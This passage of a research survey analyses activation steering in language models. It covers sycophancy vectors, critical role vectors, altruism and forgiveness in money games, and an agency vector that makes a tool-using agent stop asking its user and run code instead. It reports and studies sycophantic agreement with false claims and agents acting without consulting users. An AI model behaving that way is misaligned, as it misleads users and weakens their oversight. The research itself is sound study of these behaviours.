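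Whether the vectors for facts and opinions were interchangeable depended on the model. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, they had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind of conversation as on its own. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the similarity was −0.11, and swapping the vectors reduced their effect on the model's rate of giving in from 22 percentage points to 11 for facts and from 59 to 19 for opinions. When the researchers combined both kinds of example into one vector, the lowest rates they could reach without spoiling the responses were 11% for facts and 14% for opinions. Using two vectors with separate doses lowered these to 9% and 7%. Testing a Llama sycophancy vector only on opinions could therefore overstate its effect on factual accuracy.

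In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divided sycophancy into three modes by supposed motive: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They defined each mode as a combination of traits from HEXACO, a six-dimension model of personality that includes honesty-humility. The approval-seeking mode, for example, combines high flexibility and liveliness with low sincerity. The researchers wrote a system prompt for each mode and a neutral one, and ran Gemma-2-9B-it with all four in 948 situations that put social pressure on the model. For each situation, they then subtracted the neutral activations from each mode's activations to isolate the shift the mode caused.

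From layer 14 onward, a linear classifier could distinguish the modes perfectly from the activations. A judge model working from the text was much less accurate. It sorted responses into five categories, including a neutral and an anti-sycophantic one, and was right 57.8% of the time. It identified 72% of the approval-seeking responses, which contained the most flattery, but only 18.7% of the conflict-avoiding ones.

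The model read a different system prompt for each mode, which could explain the perfect separation of its activations. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the persona prompts and repeated the test with situations meant to bring out each mode without them. The classifier still reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But these situations also differ in wording, and the researchers accept that the classifier may be picking up regularities in the text. They don't claim that the model feels warmth or fears conflict.

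Jain and colleagues also added the main directions of each mode to the activations of a neutral run. Eight directions recovered 98% of the behavioural shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. All three modes shared one dominant direction and differed mainly in smaller components, which would explain why a general sycophancy vector has an effect in so many situations. They have not yet tested whether steering can turn one mode into another. If it can, the difference between modes might matter to users even where the text looks much the same, because the modes responded to different pressures. Flattery and appeals to status produced the most sycophancy, especially in the approval-seeking mode, and moral arguments produced the least in every mode.

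### Steering with a skeptic

All the vectors so far came from examples of sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vector for a general role could have the same effect. The researchers took role vectors from the library released with *The Assistant Axis*. Each is the normalised difference between a model's average activations when it plays a role and when it acts as its default assistant. Three of the roles were critical (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) and three were conformist (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator). For comparison, the researchers built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, using the method of Panickssery and colleagues. They tested all the vectors on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B.

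Each test question describes a user with a philosophical opinion and offers two answers, one of which matches that opinion. Before the model writes anything, the researchers read off the probability of each answer and calculate

sycophancy logit = log p(user's answer) − log p(other answer).

A positive value means the model prefers the user's answer, and 0 means it has no preference. They showed each of 300 questions with the answers in both orders, because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time. They chose each dose using one part of the questions and measured its effect on a largely separate part, so the role vectors did need some sycophancy data, but only to choose the dose.

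The first row of the table shows the unsteered values, and the rows below it show the changes from those values. The "rate" is how often the model preferred the user's answer, and changes in it are in percentage points.

| Vector | Gemma: logit | Gemma: rate | Qwen: logit | Qwen: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 59.7% | 3.00 | 84% |
| Purpose-built | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
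| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

Averaged over the three critical roles, the drop in the logit was 68% as large as the purpose-built vector's in Gemma and 98% as large in Qwen. The drop in the sycophancy rate was 103% as large in Gemma but only 62% as large in Qwen. The Judge vector accounts for most of the gap between the two measures in Qwen, because it greatly weakened the model's preference for the user's answer but seldom reversed it.

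The random vectors are another reason for caution about Qwen. They lowered its logit by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91, so the effects of the critical roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. Some of the effect in Qwen, including that of the purpose-built vector, may come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. In Gemma the critical roles stood out more clearly, at 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations.

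The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the purpose-built one, with cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.17. In Gemma, the critical roles' vectors made the model less sycophantic even though their similarities to the sycophancy direction were zero or slightly positive. Vectors that differ at the layer where researchers add them can evidently have similar effects on the output. It is unknown whether they do so through the same later computations.

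The conformist roles did not produce the reverse effect. In Gemma they raised the logit by only 0.03 on average, and results were inconsistent across test runs. Qwen was poorly suited to testing for an increase because it already preferred the user's answer 84% of the time. Its Pacifist vector also made the text repeat in loops, and the doses chosen for the other two conformist roles steered the model away from the role. The critical labels were unreliable too. Scientist and Contrarian, which Kelkar and colleagues left out of their averages, both reduced sycophancy in Gemma when the model was steered toward the role, but in Qwen when it was steered away.

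### What a forced choice leaves out

The Skeptic vector weakened both models' preference for the user's answer but did not make their judgement independent, since on average they still leaned toward whatever the user believed. When the logits are converted to odds, Gemma's preference for the user's answer fell from about 2.7:1 to 1.3:1, and Qwen's fell from 20:1 to about 3:1.

Even odds wouldn't show that a model has a considered position either. A model that answered by coin toss would have a logit of about 0 and a rate of 50%, which is better than either unsteered model and close to Gemma's rate under the Skeptic vector. A model with a considered position on free will would give the same answer whether the user believes in it, denies it or expresses no opinion. The logit doesn't test for this, because it measures only how strongly the answer follows the opinion in the prompt.

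Steering can also change the prose without changing the model's choice of answer. When a user writing as John Locke defended empiricism, unsteered Gemma called it an honour to converse with him and endorsed his view. With the Skeptic vector, it wrote, "I must respectfully disagree", but it still chose the same one of the two answers. This is a single example, but a judge reading only the prose would have counted the steering as a success.

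Errors in the other direction are also possible. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, extracted sycophancy vectors from multiple-choice questions in SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. Strong steering made the models lean heavily toward the answer "Agree", even on questions where siding with the user meant answering "Disagree". On those questions, a third of the test set, the steered models looked less sycophantic. The vectors seem to have encoded a preference for the word "Agree" along with any tendency to please the user.

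The same vectors increased sycophancy more clearly in open-ended answers. The test consisted of 20 prompts in which users sought approval for doubtful opinions, poor work, false facts or bad plans. A positive dose raised the average sycophancy score from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, with coherence near 90. OLMo 3's score barely changed, from 27 to 28. The open-ended test corrects one weakness of the forced-choice test, but its score combines praise, agreement and false claims, as the trait score did.

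Challenging a model after it answers correctly measures the loss of accuracy more directly. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that unsteered models switched to a wrong answer in 40.7% and 51.7% of such cases. Steering the attention heads lowered these rates only slightly, and steering the multilayer perceptrons sometimes did worse than no steering.

### Does the steered model also reject the truth?

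A model can score well on tests of sycophancy by disagreeing with everything. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests for this overcorrection by presenting Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of 25 topics. For example, the user thinks that cats are better than dogs in one conversation and the opposite in another. The model plays a friend in a casual chat and has to answer yes or no when asked whether it agrees.

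Even without steering, testing both sides of a question helps distinguish sycophancy from preference. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually rejected the opposite claim, so its agreement reflected a stable preference. On seven topics, including cats and dogs, it agreed with both sides, 93% of the time on average.

Buchan computed a steering vector from the difference between activations before disagreement and before agreement, and added it at layer 8 with a dose of 2. Agreement on the seven sycophantic topics fell by 89%. Agreement with well-established facts, such as the Earth being round and vaccines not causing autism, fell by 20%. The unsteered model had almost never accepted the false versions of these claims, so a test using only the false versions would have shown no harm.

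The damage depended on the prompt. With the casual prompt, a dose of 1 reduced agreement with true statements by only 3%. When Buchan dropped the request to act as a friend and asked neutrally, the same dose cut it from 100% to 70%. The neutral prompt alone had already brought agreement on the sycophantic topics down to 5%, so the vector reduced agreement with true statements even when there was almost no sycophancy left to remove.

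This seems to conflict with Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that sycophantic and genuine agreement can be changed independently. The vectors may represent different things, because Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted their examples by whether the user was right, while Buchan only contrasted agreeing with disagreeing. Layer 8 is also fairly early, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found the two kinds of agreement hardest to tell apart in early layers. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because Buchan saw the same side effect at layer 16. It is also unclear how common the problem is in other models. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the vector reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, which is too small an effect for a useful test.

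Kelkar and colleagues tested whether their role vectors overcorrect, and the published accounts of the result differ. According to the abstract on the ICML conference website, the role vectors, "unlike CAA" (the purpose-built vector), preserve accuracy when the user is correct. In the latest version of the paper, they withdraw the claimed advantage over CAA. The original keyword scoring credited the Judge vector with 14 of 16 factual answers, the Skeptic with 13 and CAA with 9, but it contained mistakes. For example, it marked CAA's response as hedging when the model plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. After regrading, the unsteered model and the Skeptic, Judge and CAA vectors all got 16 out of 16. Devil's Advocate got 13, with three answers too unclear to grade.

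Sixteen answers from one model, Qwen, are enough to rule out a vector that makes the model contradict everything, but too few to rule out a loss of the size Buchan found. Only eight of the claims were true, and a model that rejected 20% of true claims would still get all eight right about one time in six. The facts were also easy, such as whether water is an element. A single AI reviewer regraded the responses, knowing which vector had produced each one and often seeing only the first 500 characters. It gave credit whenever the correct fact was visible, even if the model also misleadingly agreed with a false premise. The result is reassuring about basic knowledge, but it doesn't show much about whether the steered model agrees and disagrees in the right places.

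### Warmth, extraversion and agreeableness

If sycophancy is partly a matter of pleasing people, steering a model toward a pleasant trait might make it more sycophantic as a side effect. An earlier paper by Jain, Yost and Abdullah, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025), proposes that sycophancy is a sum of ordinary traits. One of its hypothetical recipes is

sycophancy = flexibility + liveliness − fairness,

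where each term is a steering vector. The researchers predict that adding this sum would produce enthusiastic, strategic agreement, and that subtracting it would produce a flatter and less ingratiating tone.

The researchers had not run those experiments. Their preliminary evidence is the cosine similarity between a sycophancy vector and vectors for the six HEXACO dimensions, in Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Sycophancy was most similar to extraversion and had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It also resembled honesty-humility, which is surprising because people who flatter others for gain score low on that dimension. The researchers suggest that modesty explains the resemblance. Shared wording could also explain some of these similarities, since cheerful sentences might appear in both the extraverted and the sycophantic examples,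 so the researchers want more varied text.

Even a reliable cosine similarity between the extraversion and sycophancy vectors wouldn't show that steering a model toward extraversion makes it accept false claims. Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors had almost no similarity to the sycophancy vector and still reduced sycophancy. Similar vectors might also have different effects. A convincing test would be to add the extraversion or agreeableness vector and count how often the model abandons a correct answer.

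There is some behavioural evidence for warmth, though it comes from steering in the opposite direction. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that subtracting a sycophancy vector made a model's responses much less warm. An obvious remedy is to remove the overlap between the vectors. If s is the sycophancy vector with length 1 and w is the warmth vector, the adjusted warmth vector is

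w' = w − (w · s)s.

For example, if the sycophancy vector s is (1, 0) and the warmth vector w is (0.6, 0.8), the adjusted warmth vector w' is (0, 0.8), and adding it does not change the projection on s. But subtracting s while adding w' still made the responses less warm. The paper attributes this to the activations for sycophantic and cold responses being close together. That explanation seems to predict the opposite, because moving away from sycophancy should then also mean moving away from coldness.

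Whatever the cause, the loss of warmth makes it harder to tell whether steering has made a model more candid. Judges count validation and effusive praise as signs of sycophancy, so a colder response can get a lower sycophancy score even if it accepts the same false claim as a warmer one.

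## Whether steered models decide differently or only talk differently

Researchers can't check a model's answers against facts when the trait is something like altruism or forgiveness, so they look at its decisions instead. They give the steered model money to divide, a partner to choose or tools to use, and record what it does. If they also rate the accompanying text, they can see whether steering changed both. The models in these experiments range from 270 million to 70 billion parameters.

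### Altruism in games with money

Sun and Zhang made this comparison most directly. In each of their games, Qwen2.5-7B stated a decision and briefly justified it. GPT-4.1-mini then extracted the decision from the response and separately rated the response for altruism.

Positive doses of the altruism vector increased the average offer in all three games where the model could hand over up to $100. The Dictator Game gives the clearest evidence of a changed decision. The recipient can neither refuse the money nor repay it, so a selfish player has no reason to give anything, yet the steered model gave as much as $55 instead of $15. In the Ultimatum Game, even a selfish player might make a larger offer, because the other player can reject it and leave both with nothing. The increase there is therefore weaker evidence of altruism.

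Steering changed the justifications as well as the sums. In the Dictator Game, the word "kind" appeared 0.02 times per response without steering and 1.1 times at a dose of 3. "Utility" appeared less often as the dose rose, falling from 1.5 times per response at −3 to 0.2 without steering and 0.02 at 3.

At strong negative doses, what the model wrote no longer matched how much it offered. Down to a dose of −2, steering made its choices slightly more selfish. Beyond that, its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games rose again, even though it wrote more about utility and its altruism ratings did not rise as clearly.

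At positive doses in the Apology Game, ratings tripled but the compensation offered rose by only half. The $100 limit on offers may partly explain this gap, because any unsteered offer above about $33 could not triple. The comparison also extends to a dose of 5, although Sun and Zhang kept most of their analysis to doses within 3 because the text deteriorates at higher doses.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Altruism ratings rose fastest in this game, mainly because the steered model defected less often and the judge rated defection as unaltruistic. Because the ratings depended largely on the choices, agreement between the two adds little evidence.

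### Forgiving words and unforgiving choices

Sun and Zhang found a larger gap with a vector for forgiveness. They built it by contrasting prompts that encouraged second chances and letting go of grudges with prompts that encouraged caution and accountability. They tested the vector on eight versions of five games, at doses between −3 and 3.

Positive steering raised the forgiveness ratings in every game. But the model's choices became less forgiving as the dose rose in the Trust Game, the partner choice game and the costly punishment game.

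The Trust Game shows how this happened. The model receives $100 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player decides how much to return. In the two versions used for forgiveness, the other player had previously kept everything, and had apologised in only one of them. Without steering, the model tended to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and point out what it might gain by investing. At high doses, it wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and recommended a smaller transfer of around $30 as a measured sign of trust. The judge rated this as highly forgiving.

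A small transfer may be a sensible way to forgive someone. After a betrayal, a player could forgive the other and still be careful, sending $30 as a second chance without risking the whole $100. In their description of the trait, Sun and Zhang ask for responses that "emphasize" second chances and a willingness to restore trust, but they don't mention how much money a forgiving player should send. On this reading, the judge applied its rubric correctly, and part of the gap exists because the rubric is about attitude while the other measure is the amount of money sent.

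The dollar amount is also an ambiguous measure of forgiveness, because sending more money in the Trust Game can earn the sender more, and the unsteered model's response mentioned that possibility. A drop to $30 might mean the model had become less interested in profit, or more doubtful about repayment, without becoming less forgiving.

This defence doesn't work for the costly punishment game. Each player was meant to get an equal share of a common pool, but the other player took an extra $15. The model can pay $5 to make that player lose $15. It gets none of the money back, and the game then ends, so punishment can't improve the other player's later behaviour. If a vector makes the model sound more forgiving but also more willing to pay for punishment, it has changed the model's words and its choice in opposite directions.

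The partner choice game is harder to interpret. One possible partner had returned a fair share in eight of ten earlier games, and the other in two of ten. Both had played those games with other people, so the model had nothing to forgive. Choosing the more reliable partner is prudent, and it is unclear why a forgiving player should do otherwise.

GPT-4.1-mini selected the examples from which Sun and Zhang computed the vector and also rated the final responses, so the procedure favours a vector that produces responses that the same model rates as forgiving. They acknowledge the circularity and suggest using human raters or a different judge. A rubric that stated in advance which choices count as forgiving in each game would also help, because a reassuring explanation alone could then no longer earn a high score.

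### A generosity vector in other games

Steering can also change decisions when the model gives no explanation. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to state a gift as a single whole number and nothing else. They calculated the gift from the model's ten most likely next tokens instead of sampling an answer, keeping the tokens that were valid amounts and averaging them by probability. If the model gave a probability of 0.6 to "50", 0.3 to "0" and 0.1 to a word, they would discard the word and calculate an average gift of about $33.

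The vector came from two versions of the Dictator Game prompt that differed in one word, describing the model as a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 46.4% of the money with a neutral prompt. The generous prompt raised this only to 49.1%, while the selfish prompt lowered it to 22.1%.

To build the vector, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one, and checked that the difference kept the same sign in eight variants of the prompts. The steering vector for each layer is

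f = Σ (activation when generous − activation when selfish) × feature direction,

where the sum runs over the selected features. Suppose that a feature for equal splits has an activation of 5 under the generous prompt and 2 under the selfish one, and a feature for small amounts has activations of 1 and 4. The vector then adds 3 units of the first feature and removes 3 units of the second. The real vector combined 655 features across the layers.

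Zhang and colleagues then applied the same vector, with a neutral prompt, to games not used to build it. In the Trust Game, the average investment rose from 16.4% of the money to 43.2% at a dose of 1, and fell to 2.8% at a dose of −1. The vector had effects in the same directions on contributions to a shared fund, offers in the Ultimatum Game, and gifts in versions of the Dictator Game where the recipient got 25 cents or four dollars for each dollar given.

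These results show that a vector can change decisions beyond the task that produced it. Because the model wrote no prose before the number, they also rule out one explanation of Sun and Zhang's results, that steering changes only the prose and the model then picks a sum to match it. But without any prose, the experiment can't show whether the model's words would have matched its decisions, so it doesn't contradict the gap Sun and Zhang found for forgiveness.

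It is also less clear that the vector represents generosity. In the Ultimatum Game, Zhang and colleagues asked the model for the smallest offer it would accept. Positive steering raised that minimum. They reasonably describe this as a move toward fairness, but a responder who cared mostly about the other player's income would accept less. Positive steering made the model's number larger in every game, so a vector that simply favoured larger numbers, or numbers close to half, could produce much the same pattern.

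The researchers classified the features by the words each one promoted, then replaced their activations under one prompt with those from the other. Replacing the features related to strategy substantially changed the gifts, while replacing those related to sentiment had little effect. This suggests that the decision doesn't depend on emotional tone. But the list of strategy words includes "zero", "half", "0" and "50", some of which are possible answers to the game, so these features may act on the answer quite directly.

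The other result comes from a placebo test in which Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to three arithmetic puzzles that also require a whole number, such as finding the price of a ball from the combined price of a bat and a ball. The answers barely changed, so the vector doesn't shift numbers indiscriminately. But a puzzle with one correct answer may resist steering more than a free choice of amount. Deciding how much of $100 to put into a risky investment would be a closer comparison, because it has no correct answer and affects nobody else. The researchers gave the model this task and a similar one about saving, but they show the results only as plotted distributions and don't say how far steering moved the answers.

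Higher investment in the Trust Game is also ambiguous, because a player may invest more out of generosity or because it expects repayment. Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for what the model expects from others and tested them by asking the model to predict the other player's move. These vectors changed its predictions more than the altruism and forgiveness vectors did, so a model's own generosity and its expectations of others seem to be partly separate. Asking the model how much it expects to get back in the Trust Game would help show which had changed.

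Even the unsteered Llama model didn't seem to have a consistent level of generosity. It gave away 46.4% of the money to a player who could return nothing, but invested only 16.4% when the money would triple and some of it might come back. Each dollar sent in the second case offers more to both players. Steering raised the investment to about the level of the gift, but it isn't obvious that the model had been weighing the other player's interests in either case.

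### Risk and altruism in simulated agents

Social scientists use language models as stand-ins for human subjects, and steering gives them a way to vary one trait at a time. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) ran 40 such agents on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each agent chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens of game money and a 50% chance of winning a prize. The researchers varied the size of the prize to find the point at which agents switched to the gamble.

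An agent that cared only about the average payoff would switch to gambling when the prize reached 100. Unsteered agents switched at around 125, which makes them slightly risk-averse. The researchers then strengthened two sparse-autoencoder features, one of them labeled "Willing to take risks or make sacrifices for a goal". The steered agents switched at between about 50 and 75, depending on the strength of the steering. They had become risk-seeking, accepting a lower average payoff for the chance of a larger prize.

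A system prompt describing the agents as slightly fond of risk had a larger effect, and they began to gamble when the prize was only 20. Fan and colleagues treat this as extreme risk-seeking. But a prize of 20 is less than the guaranteed 50, so the agent does worse even if it wins, and a taste for risk can't explain the choice. The agents seem to have picked whichever option had the word "risky" in its name, like a caricature of a gambler. A vector trained on the model's own choices could set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200. The low end of that range is also below 50, so steering can produce senseless gambles too. A change in decisions can therefore be as superficial as a change in wording if the model responds to an option's label and ignores its payoff.

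The researchers also used the Ultimatum Game to measure altruism, counting an agent as more altruistic if it accepted smaller offers. Unsteered agents accepted offers above about 30 tokens out of 100, and steering could shift this threshold. However, a low threshold could also reflect selfishness. Rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so a completely selfish agent would accept any offer above zero.

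This definition conflicts with the one Zhang and colleagues used. Both teams changed a decision, but Zhang and colleagues' "generous" vector raised the smallest acceptable offer, which Fan and colleagues would count as a loss of altruism. The Dictator Game avoids this problem because keeping everything benefits only the player who decides.

In the two games, Fan and colleagues had each agent add a comment explaining its choices, but they analysed only the choices. Rating the comments for risk-taking and altruism would have shown whether words and decisions changed together in a model ten times the size of Sun and Zhang's.

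### Agents that act instead of asking

A model playing an economic game usually makes one decision. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested an agent that could take several actions in a row. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. In 50 scenarios covering coding, research, communication and data analysis, it could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Yap ran every scenario once without steering and once under each of 35 steering conditions, 1,800 runs in total.

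The steering vectors represented autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. For each trait, Yap trained a linear model on sparse-autoencoder features to distinguish prompts that called for a lot of the trait from prompts that called for little, then converted the linear model's weights into a vector for the residual stream.

At a dose of 2, the autonomy vector reduced the agent's questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and increased its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. These are counts of what the agent did, so a change of tone can't explain them.

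The other vectors had similar effects. The table shows the effect of each at a dose of 2 as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. Values above 0.8 are large by convention.

| Vector | Asks the user nothing | Other tool calls | Number of turns | Share of calls that run code or write files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
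| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly affect a single "agency axis" between deferring to the user and acting independently. The persistence vector made the agent stop sooner and the deference vector made it consult the user less, the opposite of what their names suggest. The vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, so different changes to the activations led to similar behaviour.

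The evidence for a single axis is weaker than it looks from the first column. Yap counts a run as autonomous if the agent never asks the user anything, so a run in which the agent does nothing also counts. At a dose of 5, the autonomy vector stopped the agent from using any tools, and every run counted as autonomous. The persistence and risk-taking vectors have the highest values in that column, but Yap reports that they suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. Their effects on the number of other tool calls were small and not statistically significant. The evidence for a single axis is more convincing for the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors, which clearly increased those calls.

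The choice of measure may also explain the odd result for deference. Yap's prompts defined deference as following instructions literally, avoiding challenges to the user and holding back suggestions. An assistant that behaves this way might well ask fewer questions and proceed with the task.

Even vectors that made the agent more active led it to take different actions. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user and none ran code. With the autonomy vector, 48% ran code. With the tool-use vector at a dose of 3, 88% were web searches. This difference matters when deploying the agent, because running code can do damage that a web search can't.

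Yap also tested when steering has to be applied. The autonomy vector had almost no effect when applied only while the model was writing (d = 0.02 for other tool calls at a dose of 2), compared with 0.61 when applied only while it was reading the prompt and 1.01 when applied throughout. The model seems to decide whether to ask or act before it starts writing. If other models did the same, steering only the response tokens would be a good way to change the wording without changing the decision. But most layers of this model carry information forward through a recurrent state, which ordinary transformers lack, and Yap ran this test with only one vector.

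A vector can also predict a trait without increasing it when added to a model. The linear models for risk-taking and tool use separated their prompts about equally well, explaining 79.5% and 79.2% of the variance, and used features from the same layer, but only the tool-use vector led the agent to take more actions of its own.

### Random vectors also change decisions

A changed decision is good evidence for a trait only if the change goes in the direction expected from the trait. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026), steering toward emotions changed models' decisions about as much as steering with a random vector did.

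The researchers tested models with up to about 8 billion parameters on seven kinds of game, set in wars, video games and workplaces. They made vectors for anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise from descriptions of events that had caused those emotions. For each game and emotion, they used research on people to predict whether the decision would go up, go down or stay the same.

They report two measures, drift and aligned drift. Drift is the average size of the change in a decision, as a share of the possible range. Aligned drift is the same average, except that changes opposite to the predicted direction count as negative. Suppose anger is predicted to lower two offers, both $50 out of $100. If one falls to $30 and the other rises to $70, drift is 0.2 but aligned drift is 0.

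The table gives averages across games for four of the models, answering without written reasoning.

| Model | Drift: emotion | Drift: random | Aligned drift: emotion | Aligned drift: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.074 | 0.001 |
| Phi-4 (4B) | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.074 | −0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.203 | 0.211 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

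The random vectors show that almost any disturbance of this kind would have changed the four models' decisions as much as the emotion vectors did, so drift alone is not evidence that emotions had a strong influence. The emotion vectors did have a further effect in the Llama, Phi and Qwen models, where the changes leaned slightly toward what people would do, but not in the Gemma model.

The direction of drift was clearer in some games than in others. When Lin and colleagues had models respond to offers in the Ultimatum Game, one 2.7-billion-parameter model had an aligned drift of 0.332 out of a total drift of 0.464. In a bidding game where players can get trapped into spending more and more, aligned drift was close to zero for most models and negative for several.

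In 18 of 23 models, steering changed decisions more when the models were asked to reason in writing before deciding. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early bias has more chances to build up in a longer chain of reasoning. In the Qwen3 models, longer reasoning also contained more emotional words and went with larger changes in the decision, though this doesn't show that the words caused the changes.

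Random-vector controls would be useful in the other experiments too. Zhang and colleagues included a similar control when they swapped individual features between prompts. Replacing the features most associated with reasoning tasks reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for an equal number of randomly chosen unclassified features. Sun and Zhang report no such control for their altruism vector, and neither does Yap for the agency axis.

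In Sun and Zhang's Dictator Game experiment, a control using a random vector of the same length would show how much of the rise in gifts from $15 to $55 depends on the direction of the altruism vector. At strong doses, adding and subtracting the altruism vector both raised gifts, which might happen if any large disturbance pushed the model toward a conventional answer such as an even split. At mild doses, adding it increased gifts and subtracting it reduced them slightly, as its name suggests.

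## Whether a model's self-description predicts what it does

A personality questionnaire takes much less work to run than a set of games or simulated jobs. If a model's answers predicted its choices, researchers could steer the model, read its self-report and skip most of the behavioural tests. Some work on steering already relies on self-report alone. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), for example, measures only changes in the steered model's own questionnaire answers, and cautions that a higher score doesn't show that a person would notice the trait in the model's responses.

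### Personas that change the questionnaire

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared self-reports with behaviour in twelve chat models. Ten were open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in questionnaires on the Big Five traits and on self-regulation, then took tests adapted from psychology. In the sycophancy test, the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. The risk-taking test was the Columbia Card Task, in which a player decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Gain cards earn points, but a loss card carries a large penalty and ends the round.

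Only about 24% of the links between a trait score and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, matched the human direction 82% of the time and was the only model clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues then gave the models personas through prompts, without steering. They fitted a logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether it had received the persona. The coefficient β is the change in the log odds when a score rises by one standard deviation. For self-reported agreeableness, β was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the agreeable persona was present by about 52. Sycophancy in the model's behaviour hardly predicted the persona, with a β of 0.03 (p = 0.67), or a 3% increase in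 the odds.

The researchers worded the persona in three ways, and the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. The highest value was statistically significant, so the persona had an inconsistent effect on sycophancy. A second persona, meant to raise self-regulation, increased self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking under any wording. Han and colleagues had picked sycophancy and risk-taking because they gave the most counterintuitive results in the first part of the study, which made them less likely to show an effect.

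### Questions about the task itself

Broad traits may also be the wrong thing to ask about. Even in people, a Big Five trait seldom correlates with a specific behaviour at more than 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the Theory of Planned Behavior, a social psychology framework that predicts an action from a person's attitudes and intentions toward that action. People's stated intentions correlate with their behaviour at about 0.47. A Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while an item in the new questionnaire is about how carefully the model intends to flip cards in the card game.

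The researchers tested eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1. They ran each model about 54 times, varying the sampling settings, system prompt and version of the questionnaire, and correlated self-report with behaviour across each model's runs. The table shows the averages over models.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
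| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking (card task) | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the first three tasks averaged 0.40, about as high as in people. Big Five scores reached at most 0.07 on the same tasks. The negative figures for implicit bias mean that stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped associations, a pattern psychologists have also seen in people who try to suppress a bias.

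The correlation collapsed for sycophancy because the questionnaire had been influencing behaviour later in the same conversation. Each version of the questionnaire presented a policy, such as deferring to others when uncertain, and the models tended to adopt the policy they had just assessed. When the task moved to a new conversation, self-reports stayed fairly similar to those in the shared conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but sycophantic behaviour was uncorrelated with behaviour in the matching shared-conversation run (−0.02).

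When the researchers pooled the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a positive correlation between self-reports and behavior across separate conversations. Assigning each model 30 different characters made its self-reports steadier in three quarters of the model-task combinations. But it did not restore the correlation in any of the other nine models, and for honesty the average fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

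However, a correlation across runs of one model can be near zero even when the model describes itself accurately. This would happen if the model always described itself as cautious and always played cautiously, because neither measure would vary. The 30 characters were partly meant to add variation, but they increased the spread of self-reports in only half of the combinations. Steering can add variation directly by pushing the model toward more risk and then toward less.

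### The same vector in a questionnaire and a game

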